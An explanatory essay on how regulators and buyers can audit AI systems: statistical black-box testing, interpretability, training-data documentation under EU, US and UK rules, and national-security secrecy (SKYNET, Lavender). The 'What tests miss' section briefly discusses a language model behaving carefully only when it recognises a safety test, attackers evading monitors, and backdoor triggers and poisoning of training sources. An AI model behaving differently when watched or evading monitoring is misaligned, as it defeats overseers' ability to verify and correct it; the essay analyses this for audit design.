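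Auditors who judge a system by its outputs need to decide how many bad outputs are too many. Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test, a standard method in statistics. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system meets a requirement, and rejects it only when the results would be unlikely if it were true. A system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0, where g measures how far the system is over the limit. For a detector that may miss at most 5% of pneumonia cases, g(f) is its true miss rate minus 5%.

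Suppose a supplier claims that its detector meets this limit, and an authority tests it on 200 X-rays from patients known to have pneumonia. A detector that misses exactly 5% of cases will miss ten on average, but sometimes more by chance. The authority therefore rejects the claim only if there are 16 or more misses. It will then wrongly reject a detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% about 4% of the time, and wrongly pass one with a miss rate of 10% about 14% of the time.

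With only 20 X-rays, the test is much weaker. To keep the risk of a wrong rejection below 5%, the authority would have to allow up to three misses. It would then catch the detector with the 10% miss rate only about 13% of the time. As Cen and Alur point out, a company that enjoys a presumption of compliance has a reason to hand over as little evidence as possible.

The authority could instead presume that the detector misses too many cases until the supplier shows otherwise. With 200 X-rays and the same 5% tolerance for error, the detector could miss no more than four. A detector that missed eight would fail, although it would have passed under a presumption of compliance. The supplier would then want the authority to have more evidence, because with only 20 X-rays even a perfect result would not be enough. A detector with a 5% miss rate gets a perfect result on 20 X-rays about 36% of the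 time.

Cen and Alur apply this to a New York City law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit must compare, among other things, the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The rules also require enough data for a "statistically significant" result, but do not specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair and it is, no amount of data can provide statistically significant proof of its fairness. The law is about outcomes, and Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access to enforce it, if they know what sort of people apply.

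The calculations for the detector assume that the 200 X-rays are a random sample of the cases it will be used on. If the hospital starts treating more children, the result may no longer apply. Cen and Alur also warn about running many tests. If an authority checks 20 requirements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that meets all of them has about a 64% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent.

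### Looking inside the model

An assessor with white-box access can also try to find out how the model reaches its outputs, which is the aim of interpretability research. Suppose the hospital suspects that its detector responds to the make of scanner. An analyst could run images from both makes of scanner through the network and look for a pattern of internal activity that differs between them. The analyst could then alter that pattern while the network processes an image, without changing the image, and see whether the pneumonia score changes. If it does, and the alteration has not disturbed anything else, the network is using information about the scanner.

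The analyst needs images from both scanners for this experiment, but they do not have to be training images. The experiment helps the head of radiology but not the investigator, because it does not show why the program learned to rely on the scanner. One scanner may have served a ward with more pneumonia, or someone may have labelled one scanner's images carelessly.

Multiplicity makes it more important to examine the actual model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studied a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from it for over 17% of people. The paper warns that such conflicts may lead to contradictory explanations. A defendant who asks why they got a high score therefore needs an explanation of the model that scored them, because an explanation based on the data or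 on a similar model could be wrong.

Interpretability also depends on someone asking the right question. In the scanner example, the analyst found the pattern because the hospital already suspected the scanner. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes explanations of a whole model as a way to help an expert infer that something is wrong, such as a hidden factor that affects its outputs. The paper leaves open whether assessors could check the quality of a large model's training data by examining the model alone, or whether some checks would always require the developer to disclose information about the data.

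### What tests miss

Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answers, the most they can conclude, with 95% confidence, is that the true rate is below about 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give nearly 300 harmful answers in that time. Backdoors are a worse problem, because an attacker who knows the trigger will use it deliberately, however rarely it appears in ordinary requests.

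Auditors can choose difficult inputs instead of random ones, but they have to think of them. D'Amour and colleagues, whose results are among the best arguments for testing, say that designing tests to cover the ways a system might fail is a major challenge. In their experiments, a model's performance on one stress test was often a poor guide to its performance on another. Their eye-disease test also relied on knowing which cameras had supplied the training images, because the revealing images came from a different camera. A clinic without this information could test the system on every camera it owns, which would be enough for its own purposes. A regulator approving the system for every clinic in a country would find it much harder to test every camera in use. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases that are similar to the training set and cases that are not,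 which requires knowing what was in the training set.

A system might also behave differently because someone is testing it. A language model that could recognise the style of a well-known safety test might give careful answers there and careless ones elsewhere. The results of a black-box audit match how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor tests the same version that people will use, and if that version treats test inputs like any others. Cen and Alur's claim that such results "are guaranteed to be faithful" is therefore too strong. They partly concede this at the end of their paper, where they say an auditor may still be concerned with ensuring that the evidence reflects the deployed system. Unannounced tests that use real requests and monitoring after release would both help. But Shen and colleagues note that monitoring can flag only what someone has specified as abnormal,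 and that an adversary may learn to avoid the chosen measures.

Cen and Alur also concede that a test of overall behaviour may not show whether the system made a mistake in one person's case, or what the developer should change. Black-box testing also cannot show whether the developer followed good practice or what it intended, and in much of American law, blame depends partly on intent. If two companies released detectors that missed the same cases, but only one company knew about the problem, an auditor would get identical results from both detectors.

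## The case for documentation in place of access

Written records are all that many operators can hope to get. Suppose a US federal agency scores disability claims with a program it bought from a contractor, which built it on a language model rented from another company. Neither the agency nor the contractor has seen the model's training data, and the company that trained the model won't share the data. The agency can test the program and ask for a description of the data and the training. If the program has a problem, a written record made during training might show which of the two companies knew about it.

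One could defend such descriptions as better than nothing, or argue more ambitiously that a good description would serve the agency better than the data itself.

### What a record can add

No one could read all the training data, and they probably include personal details that the agency has no good reason to hold. The developer would also want strict conditions on access because the data are so valuable to its competitors.

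Documentation can also include facts that are missing from the data. A folder of ten million documents does not show which documents the developer threw out or who wrote the labels, but people on the development team know this and can write it down in a few pages. If every bidder for a contract fills in the same form, the agency awarding the contract can compare their answers in an afternoon.

Documentation also puts responsibility on the developer, the party that knows most. An agency that receives the data has to find any problems itself and may be blamed for missing them. But if the developer states in writing that it used no medical files, and this turns out to be false, the agency can hold the developer to that statement.

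The idea of a standard form goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet would state the data set's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar short document for trained models, covering their intended uses and their test results for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues expected some developers to keep their training data private, and asked them to disclose at least basic facts about its make-up.

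Both documents were voluntary, and many developers did not write them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

### Who gets which facts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to produce records of this kind. They must write one version for the public, one for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and one for regulators, who get it only if they ask.

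For the public version, providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort and colleagues describe the template as a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the kinds and rough amount of data. The second lists sources under separate headings for public data sets, private data sets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

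For the other two versions, a voluntary code of practice from the same month, July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows beside each item who should receive it. The items follow the Act's annexes. The main ones about training divide up like this:

| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of data and their sources | By category, with large public data sets and the most heavily scraped websites named | Yes | Yes |
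| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Not required | Number of data points |
| Cleaning and filtering | Only for opt-outs and illegal content | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider selected the data and looked for bias | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Training methods, main design choices and the goal of training | Not required | Not required | Yes |

Only regulators are entitled to an account of the training procedure. A hospital that buys a finished X-ray system does not get the information in the middle column either, because it isn't building anything. It can read the public summary of any general-purpose model inside the system and the instructions for use that come with a high-risk product.

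Companies that release a model's parameters under a free and open licence still have to publish the summary, but they do not have to write the second and third versions unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

The public version disappointed some of the people who had campaigned for it. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European think tank Open Future credits the template with covering every stage from pretraining to later fine-tuning, but regrets that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of the exact figures it had proposed for the size and composition of data sets. Ranges may be enough for a copyright holder who only wants to know whether a provider scraped their site. They are less useful to someone trying to explain a model's behaviour, because the explanation may lie in the proportions, as it did in the X-ray study.

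### What a US agency must ask its supplier

For a time, the US government had a rule for buyers in the disability agency's position. It appeared in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. The rule applied when an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision affecting people's rights or safety, which would very probably include scoring disability claims. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow it.

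The agency first had to assess the quality of the data behind the system, including the training data, and their fitness for its purpose. If it could not obtain the data "after a reasonable effort", it had to get enough descriptive information from the vendor to report on the same points. It had to document:

- how the developer collected and prepared the data, and where they came from
- their quality, and how well they represented the people or cases concerned
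- why they were relevant to the task
- whether they were broad enough for the cases the system would meet, and what the agency or vendor had done about any gaps.

The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions. If it had no access to the code, model or data, it had to use other methods, such as querying the system or sending test cases to the vendor and getting back the results. Reviewers who were not directly involved in developing the system then had to check the documents. An agency that had not done all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or a waiver.

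Under this rule, an agency that couldn't get access to the data could rely on a description instead, as long as it wasn't vague. In principle, a developer could lose a federal customer by refusing to say where its data came from. But the passage doesn't define a reasonable effort, so an agency might have met that standard by sending one letter. A senior official could also waive a requirement if it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

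In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, replaced the rule. The new minimum practices require a summary of the data and a description of how the developer collected and prepared them. They do not require the agency to try to obtain the data first, so the summary is now the ordinary requirement instead of the fallback. They also do not mention provenance, representativeness or gaps. The new memo kept the independent reviewer and left the alternative tests almost word for word the same.

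OMB also replaced its 2024 rules on buying AI with a memo in April 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Under the 2024 rules, agencies could ask contractors for training logs and detailed documentation of the training procedure, according to *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In a later memo on large language models, M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB tells agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model, system or data cards, so some of the voluntary documents of 2018 and 2019 are now part of federal purchasing.

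California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires disclosure to the public instead of to government buyers. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training data sets on their websites. The summary must state the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, whether it cleaned them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. The law sets no penalty of its own, and it exempts systems that developers make for national security, military or defence purposes and offer only to federal bodies.

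The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) proposes a "system card" that comes closer than the EU summary to what an individual buyer needs. The card covers products that security agencies buy from outside suppliers. It brings together information on legal matters, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, so that the agency can judge whether a system meets its requirements. It can describe the whole product in relation to one customer's purpose, whereas the EU summary describes a model that thousands of companies may use for different things. A supplier may also tell one customer, in confidence, things it would not publish.

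### How much developers disclose

These forms are useful only if developers fill them in properly, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria for what they disclose about their main models. The companies met about 41 on average, but only 31% of the criteria on how they acquired their data and 15% of those on the data's properties, such as size, languages and subject areas. Eight met none of the five criteria on properties. No company adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to advertise the model.

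The average had been 58 in 2024. But 55 of the 100 criteria were new in 2025, and Wan and colleagues changed most of the others, so the fall alone does not show that companies became more secretive.

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, but that much of the secrecy is the companies' choice. IBM met every criterion on data, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none of the criteria on data acquisition or data properties. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were more open, perhaps because their customers ask more questions.

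The index covers models from the first half of 2025, before the EU's duty to publish summaries took effect that August. The duty seemed to change little at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four public summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

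Summaries then became much more common. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, also keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which has since reached 80. The lab grades each summary on transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct it is) and usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it). The table compares some companies' scores in the 2025 index with these later grades.

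| Company | Index: data acquisition | Index: data properties | Later model | Summary: transparency | Summary: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | Granite 4.2 | None found | None found |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Google | 33% | 0% | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
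| xAI | 0% | 0% | Grok 4.5 | C | C |

The columns are not directly comparable because the models and methods differ. Still, Mistral and xAI went from no points on data to mediocre summaries in about a year, which suggests that the legal duty had some effect. The best grades went mostly to small European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. IBM had perfect scores on data in the index, but the lab could find no EU summary for several of its recent models. The lab lists 46 models that it thinks are missing a required summary, though it calls this analysis preliminary.

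### Questions the author did not foresee

Suppose the disability program starts rejecting claims under a rule that no longer applies, and the agency wonders whether the underlying model learned the rule from outdated web pages. The developer's summary names Common Crawl as a source, but the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers who name it do not state which version they used. Each version comes from a particular period, so an agency that knew the version could search that part of the public archive for the old pages, though it still would not know whether the developer had filtered them out.

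In this case, better documentation would solve much of the problem. One extra line of documentation would let outsiders examine some of the data without the developer handing anything over. The lab also complains that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template includes a request for them.

Other questions are harder to anticipate, such as whether some of a hospital's X-rays have inverted colours. The buyer could ask a follow-up question and have the developer search the data, and a contract could require an answer within a month. This would improve on a fixed form, but it would help only a buyer who already suspects a problem.

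Developers may also be unable to answer questions about their training data. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* describes a two-year programme in which Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined leading developers. Many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data. Even an honest developer in that position can't write a reliable record without first studying its own data.

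### Penalties and spot checks

Even a clear and complete record may be false, and readers usually can't tell. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the summaries without access to the data behind them, so a developer that invented a tidy account might have scored well. A summary can also score well because its developer had few questions to answer. The summary for Bria 3.2, an image generator, scored 87% for transparency, but its developer reported using only licensed data, and the template has relatively few questions about licensed data.

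Some developers avoid making statements specific enough to be false. The AI Accountability Lab quotes Microsoft as saying it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, and Anthropic as saying it collected "some data" up to a certain date. An operator can hardly rely on either statement or hold the company to it.

Supporters of documentation can reply that people rely on company accounts without inspecting every invoice, because false accounts carry penalties and auditors check samples. The EU has part of such a system, since it can fine a company that answers a formal request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries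 or taken part in informal talks about compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives "more than thirty" as the total for all the requests, including those about safety.

These requests come before any formal proceedings. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg, says that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over cyberattacks by their models, not over training data. The number of summaries has grown, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement leads companies to publish something. It is too early to know whether enforcement makes the summaries more accurate.

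Fines may not be enough to keep a company honest when the truth could lead to a large settlement. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. If a company expects an honest summary to lead to a settlement about the same size as the maximum fine, it would pay both if it lied and was caught, but neither if the lie stayed hidden. On money alone, lying would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was at least 50%.

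This calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the risk to any manager who signs the summary. It also concerns a fact that is unusually costly to disclose. A developer has much less to gain by lying about the weather in its camera images or the share of its patients who had pneumonia, so a small chance of discovery may be enough to keep it honest. Many of the facts that would help explain a system's behaviour are probably of this kind.

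If a developer provides documentation in place of access, someone must still be able to discover a lie in it. Suppose a developer states that its data contain no medical records, and an inspector reads 300 documents chosen at random. If 1% of the documents are medical records, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one document in 10,000 is a medical record, the chance is about 3%. Spot checks of this size would usually expose serious misstatements but miss rare material, although a keyword search across all the data could find more of it.

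It is unclear whether the EU plans checks like these for general-purpose models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the training content itself, though it can act on complaints and alerts from experts. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission demand documents and further information, and evaluate a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. Unlike the Act's rules for high-risk systems, these provisions do not expressly mention access to the training data sets.

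Documentation can spare the agency from examining the training data, but penalties for false statements in the record are credible only if an inspector can still get access to the data. The inspector must also be sure that the developer is showing the data it really used, which may require technical proof.

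## The case for withholding training data on national security grounds

Governments sometimes refuse to show training data even to an official inspector. The data may reveal how a state gathers intelligence, help an enemy defeat the system, or be dangerous in anyone's hands. These reasons differ in how much secrecy they justify, and from whom.

### Sources, sensors and targets

Suppose an air force uses a program that finds missile launchers in satellite images. The developer trained it on thousands of pictures from spy satellites, in which intelligence analysts had marked every launcher they could find. An enemy who obtained the training set could measure how much detail the satellites capture and see which places the air force watches. The marks would also show which launchers the analysts had found, so the enemy could move those and leave the rest in place.

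A single image can reveal the capabilities of the satellite that took it. In August 2019, Donald Trump tweeted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site. Amateur satellite trackers used the shadows to identify the American satellite that had taken it, and outside analysts estimated that the satellite could capture details about 10 centimetres across.

Removing an informant's name from a report does not protect them if the report contains a detail that only three people knew. A large collection of reports can also reveal things that no single report would, such as which towns have no informants.

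The finished model may also need protection, because language models memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2 by having it generate large amounts of text and searching the output. If a model was trained on secret reports, its owner may have to restrict black-box access as well, which makes outside testing harder.

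National security is a very strong reason to keep training data from the public, because publication would reveal the data to every enemy at once. It is also a good reason to keep the data from most of the supplier's engineers and from operator staff who lack a security clearance or do not need the data. A drone crew, for example, could be captured and gains little from carrying the training images. A regulator with no cleared staff is also excluded, but it can fix that by getting some people cleared. Each additional reader adds some risk, so a government can reasonably insist on a small number of inspectors. Allowing none is much harder to justify, since cleared people already handle the same kind of secret every day.

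### Helping an enemy deceive or corrupt the system

The launcher program's training images might include almost no snow. An enemy who knew this could hide its launchers in snow. It could also train its own program on the same data and test disguises on it. Inputs that fool one model often fool another with similar training, and the air force would not see the failed attempts.

Knowing where training data come from also helps an enemy who wants to corrupt the next version of a program. An enemy who learns that the air force regularly retrains its program on pictures of one stretch of border knows where to stage misleading scenes. If a developer collects text from websites that strangers can edit, an attacker with a list of those websites knows where to plant misleading text.

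Keeping the weakness secret gives the air force useful time, because once an enemy knows about the snow, the air force has to gather new pictures, retrain the program and test it again. A common objection is that secrecy is a poor defence, since cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key, because designs leak. But the user of a cipher can replace a stolen key quickly, and a learned system has nothing equivalent. The air force still should not rely on secrecy alone, since the enemy may capture the system or notice when it fails.

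Training data help an enemy only as far as they help predict what the system will do. D'Amour and colleagues found in their experiments that networks with the same training had different weaknesses, which makes the data a less reliable guide for attackers as well as for inspectors. A government therefore can't easily claim both that its data wouldn't help an inspector explain the system and that they would show an enemy how to beat it. Attackers still have an advantage, because they can test several possible weaknesses and need only one to work, while an inspector hopes to find them all.

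The risk of deception is a reason to keep the data from the public and from anyone likely to pass them on, but a bad reason to keep the operator ignorant. The crew who rely on the launcher program need to know about the snow in the training pictures more than anyone else does, even if they never see the pictures themselves.

### Data that are dangerous in themselves

Some training data could help people do serious harm even if no enemy learned which system it was used to train. Most biological data are harmless, but a small part could help someone make a disease spread more easily or become more severe. This concern applies to universities and companies as much as to armies.

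Developers can sometimes avoid the security risk by leaving dangerous data out of training. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners released a DNA model called Evo 2 along with its training data. They had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, so they had no such genomes to withhold from inspectors. But developers of a program that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences may have to train it on sequences they would prefer to leave out.

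The US Atomic Energy Act is a legal precedent for this kind of secrecy. It restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment the information exists, whoever produced it.

Dangerous data should be kept from the public and from most of the supplier's staff and the system's operators. A regulator needs only a few specialists who can store the material safely and understand it, and an ordinary security clearance does not guarantee that someone can do either. The data can also stay dangerous much longer than a military secret does, because a recipe for a pathogen remains usable long after a satellite has gone out of service.

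The case for withholding data is weaker if the data are already public, as the genomes of many dangerous viruses are. It then depends on what the developer added, such as new measurements or labels that bring scattered facts together. Disclosing only whether a training set includes a family of viruses would rarely help anyone make a virus.

### What the law exempts

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not matter whether a public body or a private contractor carries out the activity. The main loser is the regulator, because a market surveillance authority has no right under the Act to examine the training data of an excluded system. (For police and border systems, which the Act does cover, Article 78(3) restricts how authorities handle sensitive documents.)

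The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to recital 24, which explains the article, the Act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as a military system later used for ordinary policing. An authority may therefore be able to examine the training data for a camera program that a company sells to both an army and airports. A version retrained on secret pictures for the army alone would be outside the Act.

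States do not have to apply the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence at all. An intelligence service can therefore avoid the convention's transparency duties, but it must still follow human rights law.

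Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, including information about the data used to develop them. Departments can leave out material that would be exempt under freedom of information law, including on national security and defence grounds. These exemptions limit what the public sees, but do not stop a department from showing the data to its own reviewers.

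Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as issued in 2019, excluded national security systems entirely. The exclusion had a wider effect than the British one, because the directive also required departments to test data for unintended bias and to keep a right to access and test proprietary systems. A Canadian security agency could still negotiate the right to access and test a system with its supplier.

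None of these exemptions forbids inspection. They leave the decision to the government, and often to the agency that wants to use the system.

### The US framework of October 2024

In the United States, the Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set special rules for AI used in national security systems, which are the intelligence, military and related systems that the ordinary federal rules left out. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty.

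Before such a use, an agency had to assess the quality of the training data, as far as practicable, and their fitness for the purpose. If it could not access the data, it had to get "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider. It also had to document, as far as practicable, the general provenance and quality of the data behind commercial models, whether the data were relevant, broad enough and from a reliable source, and how it would measure and limit errors.

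This was close to M-24-10, the rule for civilian agencies at the time, but did not require an agency to make a reasonable effort to obtain the data first. It also did not define "sufficient". A supplier might consider it enough to say that a model learned from public web pages, but an agency would learn almost nothing from that about why the model had flagged a particular person.

The framework also required realistic tests and, where practicable, an independent review. Operators had to learn about a system's limitations and expected failures, but had no right to see the training data. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time. Departments had to publish the total number of waivers each year, but the public would not know which systems they covered.

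The framework has almost certainly lost its force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds the Biden memorandum known as NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the phrase presumably covers it, since the framework was written to carry out part of NSM-25. Agencies may still have internal policies based on the old rules, because NSPM-11 requires them to update those policies only after new guidance appears.

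NSPM-11 called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials met that deadline. The policy is meant to be consistent, where appropriate, with M-25-21, the looser civilian rules that replaced M-24-10. NSPM-11 requires testing and security measures but does not specifically require anyone to examine training data. It also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never know all the rules.

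People disagree about how much has changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from an American privacy group, accuses the administration of endorsing constitutional rights in words only. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* pairs essays by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA). Horowitz finds more continuity than change. Nguyen thinks the new approach brings testing inside government and makes assurance a term of the contract. That could give agencies more power over suppliers than the old framework did, but only if they ask for information about the training data when they negotiate.

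### Commercial models trained on classified data

The Pentagon wants commercial AI companies to train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes discussions about military versions of models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Commercial language models already process classified documents to answer questions, but they are not trained on them. Under the plan, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become training data.

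A copy of the company's model would be trained on the classified data in accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department plans to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures. The report relies on a US defence official and describes a system that is still at the planning stage.

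If the plan goes ahead, perhaps nobody will be able to examine all of a model's training. The company may refuse to tell the Pentagon what data it used in pretraining, and the Pentagon will withhold the classified reports from nearly everyone at the company. Suppose the model wrongly describes a village as hostile. The cause might be old news articles in the company's data, a biased set of intelligence reports, or the way the two stages of training interacted. An investigator would need a security clearance and the company's cooperation to compare these explanations.

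Even staff with security clearances may be unable to inspect a model's training data. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models, so one agency might run a model that another had trained on its own secrets. Intelligence agencies normally share secrets only with people who need them for their work, so the staff using the model might know less about its classified training data than the agency that trained it.

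These plans are different from the agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026, which let companies deploy models on its classified networks. Permission to use a model on secret documents does not include permission to train it on them. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight companies in the agreements, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven.

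Agencies could also do more of the training themselves. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) reports on a product that lets them train and customise models on their own data, including on networks cut off from the internet, and keep the resulting parameters. The agency then acts as the developer in the last stage of training and can inspect everything it added. If it starts from someone else's open-weight model, it may still know little about the earlier stages.

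OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a panel discussion about models trained on classified data from several laboratories. The panel said the field had not settled who owns such a model when one party supplies the data, another runs the computers and a third pays for the work. Until the parties settle ownership in a contract, it will be unclear who can authorise an inspection.

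The public has had trouble seeing even the contracts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages about the military's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, showed that all four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information.

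One of these documents led to a dispute over how OpenAI would adapt a model for the military. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", which might well have required further fine-tuning. OpenAI denied agreeing to this. *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*, a report by the Italian site Punto Informatico, says the company explained that the wording came from an early draft and was not in the signed contract. The Intercept replied that it had requested only final contracts and that nothing marked the document as a draft. The Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the final version, then said it was a draft. Outsiders could not settle the matter by examining the model or its training and could only compare the parties' statements.

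### SKYNET and Lavender

Critics worry that the secrecy that protects sources also hides bad work. Their best-known example is SKYNET, an NSA program that searched for al-Qaeda couriers in the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. The public learned about it in 2015, when The Intercept published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

According to the slides, the NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. Analysts trained the program on six of them, along with a random sample of other phone users, and tested whether it could find the seventh. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, and a later version reduced this to 0.008%. Across 55 million phones, those rates come to about 99,000 and 4,400 people.

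The miss rate was also very uncertain. If a program misses three or four couriers out of seven, its true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the technology site Ars Technica in 2016 that there were too few known cases to train and test the program properly.

One slide showed a high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed al-Qaeda leaders and denied belonging to the group. His score would make sense if the program had learned to recognise people who travel to meet militants. Training on seven couriers and a random sample of the population would give it little chance to learn the difference between a courier and a reporter.

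US officials did not publicly defend the method or explain how the NSA used the scores. The slides show a program for finding people of interest, and analysts may have checked its results carefully. The slides do not show that anyone ordered a strike because of a score alone, though some headlines at the time suggested that SKYNET had killed thousands of innocent people.

Security was a good reason to hide the couriers' names, but a weaker reason to hide that there were only seven. Publishing the number would have revealed to al-Qaeda how few of its couriers the NSA had identified, which is useful to an enemy. An independent reviewer with a clearance, however, could have learned the number at very little risk and would immediately have had grounds to question the program's error rates.

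The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli military system, is about which people were used as examples to train it. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people who shared them.

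A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the system may have become more likely to flag other civilians whose phone use resembled that of those workers.

Testing might not have revealed this. Abraham's sources said that a check of several hundred people found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. An inspector would need to see how the team chose its examples, as well as the accuracy score.

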